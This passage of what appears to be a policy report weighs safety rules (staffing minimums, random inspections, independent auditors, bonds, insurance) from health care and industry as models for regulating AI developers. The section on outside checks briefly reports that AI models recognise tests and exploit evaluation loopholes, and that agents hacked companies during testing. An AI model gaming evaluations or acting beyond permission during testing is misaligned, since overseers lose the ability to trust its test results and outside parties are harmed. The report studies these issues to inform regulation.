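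These results fit poorly with Gupta and colleagues' calculation that the frontline hours lost after buyouts, mostly assistants' hours, could explain most of the additional deaths in their smaller estimate. Both could still be right if removing assistants does more harm than adding them does good, or if the other studies' quality measures missed some deaths.

Nursing homes also don't fully obey staffing rules. Paek, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *The Impact Of State Nursing Home Staffing Standards On Nurse Staffing Levels* that homes raised staffing by less than new state standards required, possibly because inspectors focus on quality of care and give homes some leeway on staff numbers. The Economic Policy Institute reports that over half of American nursing homes broke the federal staffing standard on at least one day in 2018, and 7% on at least 30 days.

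Rachel Werner and colleagues tested whether higher staffing minimums force homes to close, as owners have long argued, using data on nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023. Eleven of those states had no minimum and served as a comparison. Minimums raised staffing without causing closures, according to Penn LDI, the health-economics institute that Werner directs. Labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year per home, but revenue from patients rose by about $546,000.

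Werner can't fully explain the additional revenue. Homes may have admitted more Medicare patients, who bring in more money, states may have raised what they pay for Medicaid residents, or owners may have released profits they had been keeping in related companies. If the states paid for the new staff, the study is little help in predicting the effects of an unfunded minimum. LeadingAge, a nursing-home association that opposed a federal minimum, points out that the added staff were practical nurses and assistants, and that the researchers didn't check whether homes had cut other departments, such as housekeeping.

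All these results are averages across many homes. They don't show whether a minimum protects residents of the homes that are shortest of money.

### The federal minimum that never took effect

In May 2024 the US government adopted minimum staffing standards that would have stopped nursing homes from replacing all their registered nurses with assistants. *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, describes the standards and their repeal. Homes would have needed 3.48 nursing hours per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from assistants, with a registered nurse on site at all times.

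The required total was hard to meet. The homes in Antill and colleagues' data provided about 293 nursing hours a day per 100 beds, enough to meet the minimum only if 84 or fewer of those beds were occupied.

Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reports that Republican-led states and industry groups sued, calling the rule an existential threat to nursing homes. In 2025 a federal court in Texas ruled that the health department had exceeded its authority, and a court in Iowa also threw out the main requirements. On July 4, 2025, Congress barred the department from enforcing them until September 30, 2034. The department then repealed them, effective February 2, 2026.

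Nursing homes must again have a registered nurse on duty for only eight consecutive hours a day. They must still assess what staff their residents need, according to *CMS Issues Rule Repealing Minimum Staffing Mandate*, a notice from the trade association VHCA. CAHF's *States Push CMS for New Staffing Rules Targeting For-Profit Nursing Homes* (2026) reports that in February California's attorney general urged CMS to replace the repealed rule with one that tailors staffing minimums to different homes.

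CMS argued that rural and tribal areas don't have enough nurses, so homes there might close even if they could apply for exemptions. Werner and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, but most state minimums were lower than the federal one, and homes can't use a subsidy to hire nurses who don't live nearby. Werner's team had projected that the federal minimum would save about 13,000 lives a year, but it never took effect, so nobody can check that figure.

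The budget law that suspended the minimum also cuts federal spending on Medicaid, which provides about two-thirds of nursing homes' revenue. Congress therefore removed a safeguard while increasing the financial pressure on the homes it would have covered. Rules that cost an industry money are generally vulnerable in this way, because the industry has the strongest reason to fight them when its finances are worst.

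### Nurse ratios in Queensland

Hospitals in Queensland, Australia, provide better evidence that a staffing rule can save lives. In 2016 the state required selected hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others, using the records of about 489,000 patients.

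Two years later, the odds of dying within 30 days had fallen by 11% at hospitals with the ratio and risen by 7% at the comparison hospitals, though the rise could be chance. The odds at hospitals with the ratio therefore fell by about 17% relative to the comparison hospitals (0.89 / 1.07 = 0.83). Readmissions rose by 6% at the comparison hospitals and did not change at hospitals with the ratio.

Hospitals where staffing improved more also had better results, and each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. This is evidence that the nurses made the difference, although the result is only just significant and the staffing figures come from surveys of nurses. The state did not choose the hospitals at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the effect.

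One reason for the better results may be that a hospital can't meet a nurse ratio by hiring assistants. *A Study of Acute Care Staff & Patient Outcomes* (Iribarren, Flaxman and colleagues, 2022) found that at larger hospitals in Washington State, a higher share of nurses among the staff was associated with fewer deaths, while the total number of staff per patient was not. This is only a correlation, and hospital representatives told the researchers that a single ratio for every hospital would be a mistake.

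McHugh and colleagues estimate that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. But a hospital has to pay the nurses before it gets any savings, which is difficult if it has no cash. An American hospital that insurers pay per admission could also lose income when fewer patients come back.

### Limits on trainee doctors' hours

A study of American teaching hospitals compares rich and poor organisations, which the studies of nursing homes and Queensland don't. In 2003 the body that accredits doctors' training limited trainees to 80 hours of work a week. Hospitals then had to leave some of the trainees' work undone or pay other staff, who cost more, to do it. If poor hospitals left more of it undone than rich ones, their patients should have fared worse after the change.

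*Teaching hospital financial status and patient outcomes following ACGME duty hour reform* (Navathe, Silber and Small, 2013) used records of 3.6 million Medicare patients at 869 hospitals. It sorted the hospitals into quarters by financial health and compared how their death rates changed in the two years after the reform. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the odds ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.02. Surgical patients' chances of an unusually long stay showed small but statistically significant differences.

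This is reassuring for regulators who worry that an unfunded rule will backfire at poor hospitals, but it doesn't show that the rule protected patients there, and poor hospitals may have complied less. *Changes in Hospital Mortality Associated with Residency Work-Hour Regulations* found that deaths fell among high-risk medical patients at teaching hospitals overall, with no significant change among surgical patients.

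### A staffing minimum for AI

An equivalent rule for AI developers would fix how much staff time, computing power or calendar time goes to safety. Nobody has tried such a rule on real developers. In Gan's race model, described earlier, catastrophe was still more likely than not when developers had to devote a minimum share of computing power to safety.

The nursing-home studies suggest how a safety-testing rule might fail. A developer required to run a certain number of tests could automate them and lay off its human experts. A minimum number of days for outside testing would be harder to get around. It would also reduce competitive pressure, because rivals would have to wait too.

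The equivalent for hospitals that adopt AI would be a duty to test each tool on their own patients. The rule would have to define a test more strictly than the national survey of hospitals does. It would also have to exempt hospitals with too few patients to get a useful result, or provide them with a shared testing service.

### Random workplace inspections

Inspections can make neglect expensive sooner, because a company may have to pay a fine this year even if no accident happens for a decade. Researchers can't test whether inspections work by simply comparing inspected companies with others, since inspectors often visit after an accident. Injuries usually fall after a bad year anyway, so the comparison would overstate the effect of inspections.

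Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some companies in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison companies, injuries at the inspected companies fell by 9.4% (with a confidence interval of about 2% to 18%) and injury costs fell by 26%.

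The researchers counted insurance claims instead of using the injury logs that companies keep for inspectors. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order companies to fill them, so an inspection can make injuries appear to rise. The fall in claims lasted at least five years, as Levine (2012) told a congressional committee.

The inspections didn't seem to cause financial trouble. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Credit ratings, sales and employment didn't change significantly either. The average company's injury insurance costs were about $25,000 a year, so a 26% fall would save about $6,600, and fewer lost working days would save more.

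These companies had perhaps been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves, as Cohn and Wardlaw would expect of companies short of cash. But the results don't show whether such companies improved as much as the rest. The study covered only single-site companies, and it couldn't measure how much the threat of inspection makes other companies more careful.

Additional random inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at some factories, but compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suspect that the additional inspectors went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose where to send inspectors, half the factories received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to pollute most might receive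 ten. The researchers' model implies that visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

A regulator could use signs of financial distress to help choose where to send inspectors. That would improve on random visits only if the signs predict harm better than a single hospital's profit margin does. A few random visits would still help the regulator find problems that the targeted inspections miss.

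### Auditors who depend on the firms they check

Governments often let companies hire private auditors instead of sending inspectors. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial of a different system. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, describes the changes:

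- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Of the 473 factories in the trial, 233 had the new system. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was typically higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the pollution readings they reported were 50 to 70% higher, according to UChicago Urban Labs' *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. False reports fell by 23 percentage points, which implies a drop from about 29% to 6%.

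The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to face a penalty. This is strong evidence that honest audits can change what a company does. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether auditors became honest because factories no longer chose and paid them, because someone might repeat their measurements, or because they were paid more for accuracy. A regulator that copied only one of these changes might get a weaker result.

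### Outside checks on AI developers

Most outside evaluators of AI models also depend on the developers they check to give them access before a release. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". He believes this dependence causes several of the evaluators' other problems.

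Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Developers often give several groups one shared connection with a cap on its use, so the evaluators can't run large tests in the time they have. Evaluators are also short of money. One evaluation company wanted to test whether models could find serious, unpublished software flaws, but doing this responsibly would have meant buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Financial pressure can therefore weaken the checks on a developer even if the developer is rich.

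Paying evaluators from a central fund and giving them a legal right to access, as in Gujarat, would address only some of these problems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a well-paid and honest evaluator could still miss a dangerous capability. A check just before release also comes too late for some harms. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies during testing, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm before anyone releases it.

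An evaluator that relies on a developer's cooperation can still criticise it in public. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on evidence Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. This is only one case, but it shows why access is valuable. Nobody has measured whether such reviews make developers spend more on safety.

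A government can compel a company to hand over documents, so it does not have to rely on the company's goodwill. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An investigation of past conduct differs from the random inspections in California, and its effect on safety is also untested.

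### Published scores and how to improve them

Publishing information is meant to ensure that poor safety damages an organisation's reputation. Medicare, for example, rates nursing homes from one to five stars, based on inspections, staffing and measures of residents' health. If enough families use the ratings to choose a home, an owner who cuts care should lose residents sooner. This works less well on an owner who doubts the home will survive long enough to benefit from a better reputation.

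Organisations can also improve a score without becoming safer. A nursing home can admit healthier residents, as homes did after private equity buyouts, and a company can leave injuries out of its records. Levine describes how the federal workplace safety agency fined a few large American factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. The injury rates that very large factories reported then more than doubled. Presumably most of that rise came from better records and the earlier figures had been much too low.

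Voluntary safety awards can also mislead by making an ineffective programme look successful. Levine considers a US programme that admits only workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average. Suppose 100 workplaces adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Some will have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those can join. The members will then have better records than other workplaces and seem to have improved. The new voluntary certification for hospitals' use of AI could look successful for a similar reason if the hospitals that apply are already careful.

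Nursing homes' payroll-based staffing figures are harder to manipulate than some other records, because inflating them would require an owner to falsify what the home paid its workers. A comparable record for AI developers would show when outside testers received a model, how many hours they spent testing it and when the company released it.

Disclosure can also reveal a problem without stopping it. Nursing-home owners in Illinois kept paying inflated rents and fees to their own companies even though they had to report the payments.

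### AI transparency laws

Most rules for managing AI risk are still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues. They counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Three laws make parts of these frameworks mandatory. The table describes the largest developers' main duties under these laws, and it shows the two American laws as their states enacted them.

| Law | Main duties | Start date | Highest fine |
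|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Test models for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

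None of the three sets a minimum number of safety staff or days of testing. SB 53 mostly holds a developer to its own framework, which the developer may weaken if it publishes the change and gives its reasons. A law like this would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, a change the company announced anyway. But it would make it riskier for a company to break a promise quietly instead of officially dropping it.

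Only the larger fines could outweigh the cost of delay. Suppose the hypothetical developer described earlier, with $50 billion in annual revenue, has promised 14 days of testing in its framework. Waiting would cost it about $192 million, so a fine of $1 million would hardly affect its decision. If skipping the tests broke EU law, the highest fine would be $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the cost of waiting if the developer thought its chance of having to pay it was above about 13%. The American laws probably depend more on embarrassment, lawsuits and worried investors than on their fines.

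SB 53's duty to publish a framework applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies the expense but leaves out many of those most likely to be short of cash. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including some rules that apply to adopters, until December 2027 and August 2028.

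Researchers have tested staffing minimums, workplace inspections and independent audits by comparing organisations that were subject to them with others that weren't. None of these AI laws seems to have been tested this way. A good test will be difficult because the laws cover nearly all the leading developers at once, leaving few similar companies for comparison. Researchers could compare developers just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, but there may be only a handful of each. A regulator could learn more by copying the trial in Gujarat. The regulator could assign evaluators to new models at random, pay them from a common fund for half of the models, and have a second team repeat some of the tests on both halves.

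## Rules that change who pays for harm, and who can run short of money

A rule that requires a nursing home to hire more nurses doesn't give it the money to pay them. Other buffers change how much an organisation receives, how much it can owe, or who pays when it harms someone. In the precaution inequality described earlier, they mostly change λ (the extra cost of spending when cash is scarce), s (the chance of surviving long enough to pay) and A (the assets available to victims).

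### Paying more for care

*Incentivizing Better Quality of Care* (Hackmann, 2019) uses data from Pennsylvania to estimate that raising Medicaid rates by 10% for all nursing homes would increase the number of skilled nurses per resident by 8.7%. It estimates that more competition between homes would increase that number only slightly.

A higher Medicaid rate lowers λ at a nursing home that is short of cash, and it also gives richer homes a reason to hire. Suppose Medicaid pays $220 a day for a resident whose care costs $200. A 10% increase in the rate raises the home's daily profit on that resident from $20 to $42, so it loses more than twice as much when a family chooses a better home. This raises R, the cost of a damaged reputation.

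The 8.7% is a model prediction, and the data come from the early 2000s. The American Economic Association points out that assisted-living centres now care for some of the healthier people who would once have gone to a nursing home.

Most of the extra money could also go to things other than nurses. A home with 100 Medicaid residents would receive about $803,000 more a year. If it spends $1.5 million on skilled nurses, employing 8.7% more would cost about $130,000. The rest might pay for assistants or repairs, but the owner could take it as profit or through inflated rent.

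Governments can reduce this leakage by attaching conditions to the money. Some states tie Medicaid rates to staffing levels and staff experience, as Antill and colleagues note. But a nursing home with no cash can't hire nurses first and get paid later, so a government may have to pay part of the money in advance. A grant to a rural hospital for AI software could work the same way, with some of the money paid at the start and the rest once the hospital reports the results of its local evaluation.

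### Bonds for Texas oil producers

An old oil well can pollute groundwater unless someone plugs it. Plugging brings in no revenue, so a producer that is about to close has little reason to pay for it. The Hamilton Project (2023) points out that most American natural gas producers are small or medium-sized, which makes the judgment-proof problem worse in that industry than in many others.

A bond guarantees that money will be available for the clean-up. Typically the producer pays an insurer a premium, and the insurer pays the state up to a fixed amount if the producer fails to do it. A Texas law of 2001 required all oil and gas producers to have a bond. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums on each producer's finances and safety record. A careless producer therefore had to pay more straight away, whether or not it would survive long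 enough for anyone to sue it.

In the earlier example, the firm with $30 million of assets skipped a $2 million precaution because it would have saved only $1.2 million. If the firm must insure against the full $100 million of harm, a fair premium is $10 million without the precaution and $6 million with it. The precaution now saves $4 million, so the firm buys it. But the firm's expected costs rise from $3 million to $8 million, and it will close if it doesn't earn enough to cover them.

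The insurer has to be able to check whether the firm took the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the firm has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small Texas producers did much less environmental damage after the law and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The figures below come from the paper's online appendix. Orphan wells are unplugged wells whose operator has gone out of business.

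| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry in a year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Orphan wells per lease, among departing producers | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 25% |
| Well blowouts | Down 69%, or 51% relative to Louisiana |

The smallest producers were the most likely to leave. Among firms producing since before 1997, 28% of the smallest fifth left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. About 7% of the largest fifth left in each of those years.

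The causal evidence is strongest for production. Producers needed the bond when they renewed their annual licence, and the regulator had already assigned each one a renewal month. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already needed a bond with those that did not yet. Output at the smaller producers fell by about 5% once they needed a bond, and it did not fall at renewals in other years.

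For violations and blowouts, he had to compare the years before and after the law. Texas changed other rules at about the same time, but those changes were mostly procedural. The comparison with Louisiana makes an industry-wide change a less likely explanation for the fall in blowouts. Part of the improvement came from the worst producers leaving, so the overall improvement doesn't measure how much more careful the remaining producers became.

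A bond does little good if it is too small. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a campaign group, cites a government finding from 2019 that the average bond on federal land was $2,122 per well, while cleaning up a well cost about $71,000. A producer that walked away would have saved nearly $69,000 per well. Until June 2024, the minimum bond for all of a producer's federal wells in one state was $25,000, an amount set in 1951. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) puts the new minimum at $500,000. For a producer with 100 wells, that would pay to clean up only seven at $71,000 each. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that the bonds required by 11 of 13 states were also too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

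Debt can weaken liability too. Boomhower explains that a firm could escape liability by pledging all its assets to lenders, if the lenders had to be paid before the victims. Texas prevents this by putting the state's claim for clean-up costs ahead of the lenders' claims. Without a similar rule, an AI developer that had pledged its data centres to lenders might have little left to compensate people it harmed.

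### Limiting debt

Antill and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit how much health-care firms borrow, as they already do for banks, insurers and utilities. In the earlier buyout example, the buyer borrowed $5 million of the $6 million price, so the nursing home owed $400,000 a year in interest but had only $200,000 of profit to pay it. If the buyer could borrow only 40% of the price, yearly interest would be $192,000, which the home could pay without cutting staff. The buyer would also have $3.6 million of its own money at stake instead of $1 million.

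Governments could also make debt less attractive without banning it. Several US government agencies subsidise health-care providers' borrowing, and regulators can consider interest costs when they set payment rates. Antill and colleagues suggest ending both practices.

A debt limit for health-care providers is still a proposal. Evidence that debt can harm patients and workers supports it, but the hospital studies also found that patients suffered when hospitals could not borrow cheaply. A strict limit could leave a struggling hospital without a loan it needs. Regulators could restrict only the debt used to buy providers, but that would not cover most bankrupt nursing homes, since few had recently been through a private equity buyout. A limit that ignored leases would also encourage owners to sell a nursing home's building and have the home rent it back.

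The American College of Physicians, a doctors' organisation, proposed different measures in May 2026. It called for more transparency about private equity ownership, stricter enforcement of competition law, and protection for doctors' clinical decisions, according to AJMC's *Private Equity Oversight Gaps Threaten Patient Safety, ACP Warns* (2026). Federal regulators automatically review only purchases above $111.4 million, so a firm could buy 20 medical practices for $10 million each, spending $200 million, without triggering a review. Closing this gap could expose or stop some harmful purchases, but it wouldn't directly limit the debt used in the others. AJMC reports no test of how the proposals would affect patients.

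### Keeping staff through a bankruptcy

Bankrupt nursing homes lost experienced workers even though the homes were trying to keep them. Making a precaution cheaper or harm more expensive wouldn't solve that problem. Antill and colleagues propose requiring homes to pay any wages they owe as soon as they file for bankruptcy. Workers who are owed wages are creditors, so the home must notify them of the filing. Paying them immediately would remove that requirement, and fewer might leave, but they would also lose a warning that their jobs could be at risk.

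A more drastic proposal is for regulators to take temporary control of failed providers, as they do with failed banks, and guarantee employees' jobs until a financially healthy buyer takes over. Neither proposal has evidence from a trial. Lenders might also charge nursing homes more if they expected to rank behind workers in a bankruptcy, which would make it harder for solvent homes to borrow.

### Liability and insurance for AI

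AI companies face lawsuits under existing law. Drawing mostly on a US-focused database, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, identified 173 suits involving generative or frontier AI filed between 2023 and 2025. The suits include copyright disputes as well as claims about safety.

Companies' existing insurance probably covers most small AI accidents. Many policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and Trout notes that American courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the customer's favour. Insurers call this "silent coverage". It can make companies less careful, because an insurer that has not priced the risk offers no discount for reducing it. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had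 mature controls for autonomous AI agents.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and they already exclude many of the worst disasters it might cause, such as war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers cover AI explicitly but exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model's supplier. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Under this exclusion, a hospital that relied on its supplier's tests could insure its AI and still have to pay for the supplier's mistake.

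Trout proposes requiring developers to carry insurance, but only for catastrophes. Developers could not use an insurer they own outright, because they would still bear the risk themselves. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Competing insurers sometimes charge too little to win business, and a mutual with no rivals would have less reason to do that. Its members would also pay for one another's accidents, so each would want the others to be careful.

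A mutual could also reduce competitive pressure by requiring all its members to run the same tests before a release. No member would then lose customers to another that skipped the tests. But the members might agree on lenient tests to save money, and competition law could limit what they agree on. The mutual doesn't exist yet. Trout works for an insurance company and so has an interest in the idea.

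Fair premiums would be difficult to set because, according to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so past claims quickly become a poor guide to future ones. They suggest basing premiums partly on how well a system performs in tests. A hospital or developer with good results would then pay less straight away, which would cover some of the cost of testing. But if models behave better when they recognise a test, insurers will charge too little.

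### When the harm is too large to insure

Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies have no more than $20 billion of commercial cover. In mid-2025, he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay an unexpected bill of that size, but many AI start-ups could not. Anthropic's finances have improved greatly since, and the $131 billion it held in October 2026 would cover such a bill.

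*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that, if nobody took further precautions, dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. These are opinions rather than measured frequencies, but they suggest that developers and regulators should plan for losses far above $20 billion.

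Suppose an AI disaster would cost $3 trillion, and the 14 days of testing in the earlier example would cut its probability from 0.10% to 0.05%. The tests would cost the developer $194 million, mostly through delay, and would prevent $1.5 billion of harm on average. The table shows how much the tests would save a developer with $200 billion of assets, assuming that insurers could measure the reduction in risk and adjust the premium.

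| Money available to pay for the disaster | Total | Saving from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's assets | $200bn | $100m |
| Assets and $20bn of commercial insurance | $220bn | $110m |
| Assets and $200bn of cover from a mutual | $400bn | $200m |
| Enough to pay for all the harm | $3tn | $1.5bn |

Commercial insurance hardly changes the developer's incentives, so the developer still skips the tests. A mutual insurer offering ten times as much cover would make the tests only just worthwhile. No private insurer could cover the whole disaster, because all American property and liability insurers together have only about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, according to Trout.

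Insurance makes more difference to a small developer. A developer with $1 billion of assets would save $0.5 million by running the tests if it had no insurance, and $10.5 million if it had $20 billion of cover. In Texas, too, the bonds mainly changed what small firms did. But $10.5 million is still less than 1% of the harm the tests would prevent.

For losses above about $50 billion, Trout and colleagues suggest other sources of money, including government guarantees and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A free government guarantee would help victims but give developers no extra reason to prevent the disaster. Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium based on the risk, which would work like a tax on dangerous development.

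In the example, such a premium could give the developer a reason to run the tests, but only if the government could tell a 0.10% risk from a 0.05% one. Nobody can reliably measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. A regulator could instead require the tests, which would still take judgement but would not depend on an exact price for the risk.

### Money set aside for safety

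In good years, a developer could also set aside money that it could spend only on safety. If its safety team costs $100 million a year, a reserve of $200 million would fund the team for two years after investors stopped providing money. This would lower λ for safety work without making the company richer overall.

The evidence for this is indirect. Hospitals with more cash protected their patients better when credit became scarce, but they could spend that cash on anything. A developer might also cut its ordinary safety budget by the amount it put into the reserve. And a reserve would do little to reduce competitive pressure, because most of the cost of testing in the earlier example came from the delay.

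The table compares these buffers with the ones that prescribe staffing, inspection or disclosure. Few of them relieve competitive pressure.

| Buffer | Mechanism | Best evidence | Setting | Pressure it addresses | Status in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum staffing | Stops owners from cutting staff below a fixed level | Odds of death fell 11%, but results in US nursing homes are mixed | Hospitals in Queensland | Owners' demands | No tested equivalent; a shared minimum testing time could also ease competition |
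| Random inspections | Make neglect expensive sooner | Injuries fell 9.4% | Workplaces in California | Owners' demands | Untested |
| Auditors paid from a central fund | Make auditors less dependent on the firms they check | False reports fell 80%, though the trial also made other changes | Factories in Gujarat | Owners' demands | Untested; most evaluators rely on developers for access |
| Disclosure | Raises R | Weak: owners kept paying inflated rents that they had to report | Nursing homes in Illinois | Owners' demands | Law in California and the EU, and in New York from January 2027 |
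| Higher payment | Lowers λ and raises R | Hackmann predicts 8.7% more skilled nurses for 10% more money | Nursing homes in Pennsylvania | Shortage of cash | Grants for AI in rural hospitals; effect on testing unknown |
| Liability | Makes firms pay for harm, up to A | Small producers caused less damage once bankruptcy protected them less | Oil producers in Texas | None directly | Existing law applies |
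| Bonds and compulsory insurance | Add to A and charge for risk now | Boomhower found 65% fewer orphan wells per lease | Oil producers in Texas | None directly; can worsen a shortage of cash | Proposal |
| Debt limits | Raise s and the owners' stake | None; proposal by Antill and colleagues | Health care | Owners' and lenders' demands | Untested |
| Stricter review of buyouts | Exposes or blocks harmful purchases | None; proposal by the American College of Physicians | Health care | Owners' demands | Untested |
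| Wage guarantees or public control in bankruptcy | Keep experienced staff | None; proposal by Antill and colleagues | Nursing homes | Shortage of cash | Untested |
| Industry mutual | Adds to A and makes members pay for one another's accidents | None; proposal by Trout | AI developers | Competition, if all members must run the same tests | Proposal |
| Government cover with risk-based premiums | Charges for harm above A | None; proposal by Trout | AI developers | None directly | Proposal |
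| Safety reserve | Lowers λ for safety work | Indirect: hospitals with more cash protected patients better | US hospitals | Shortage of cash | Untested |
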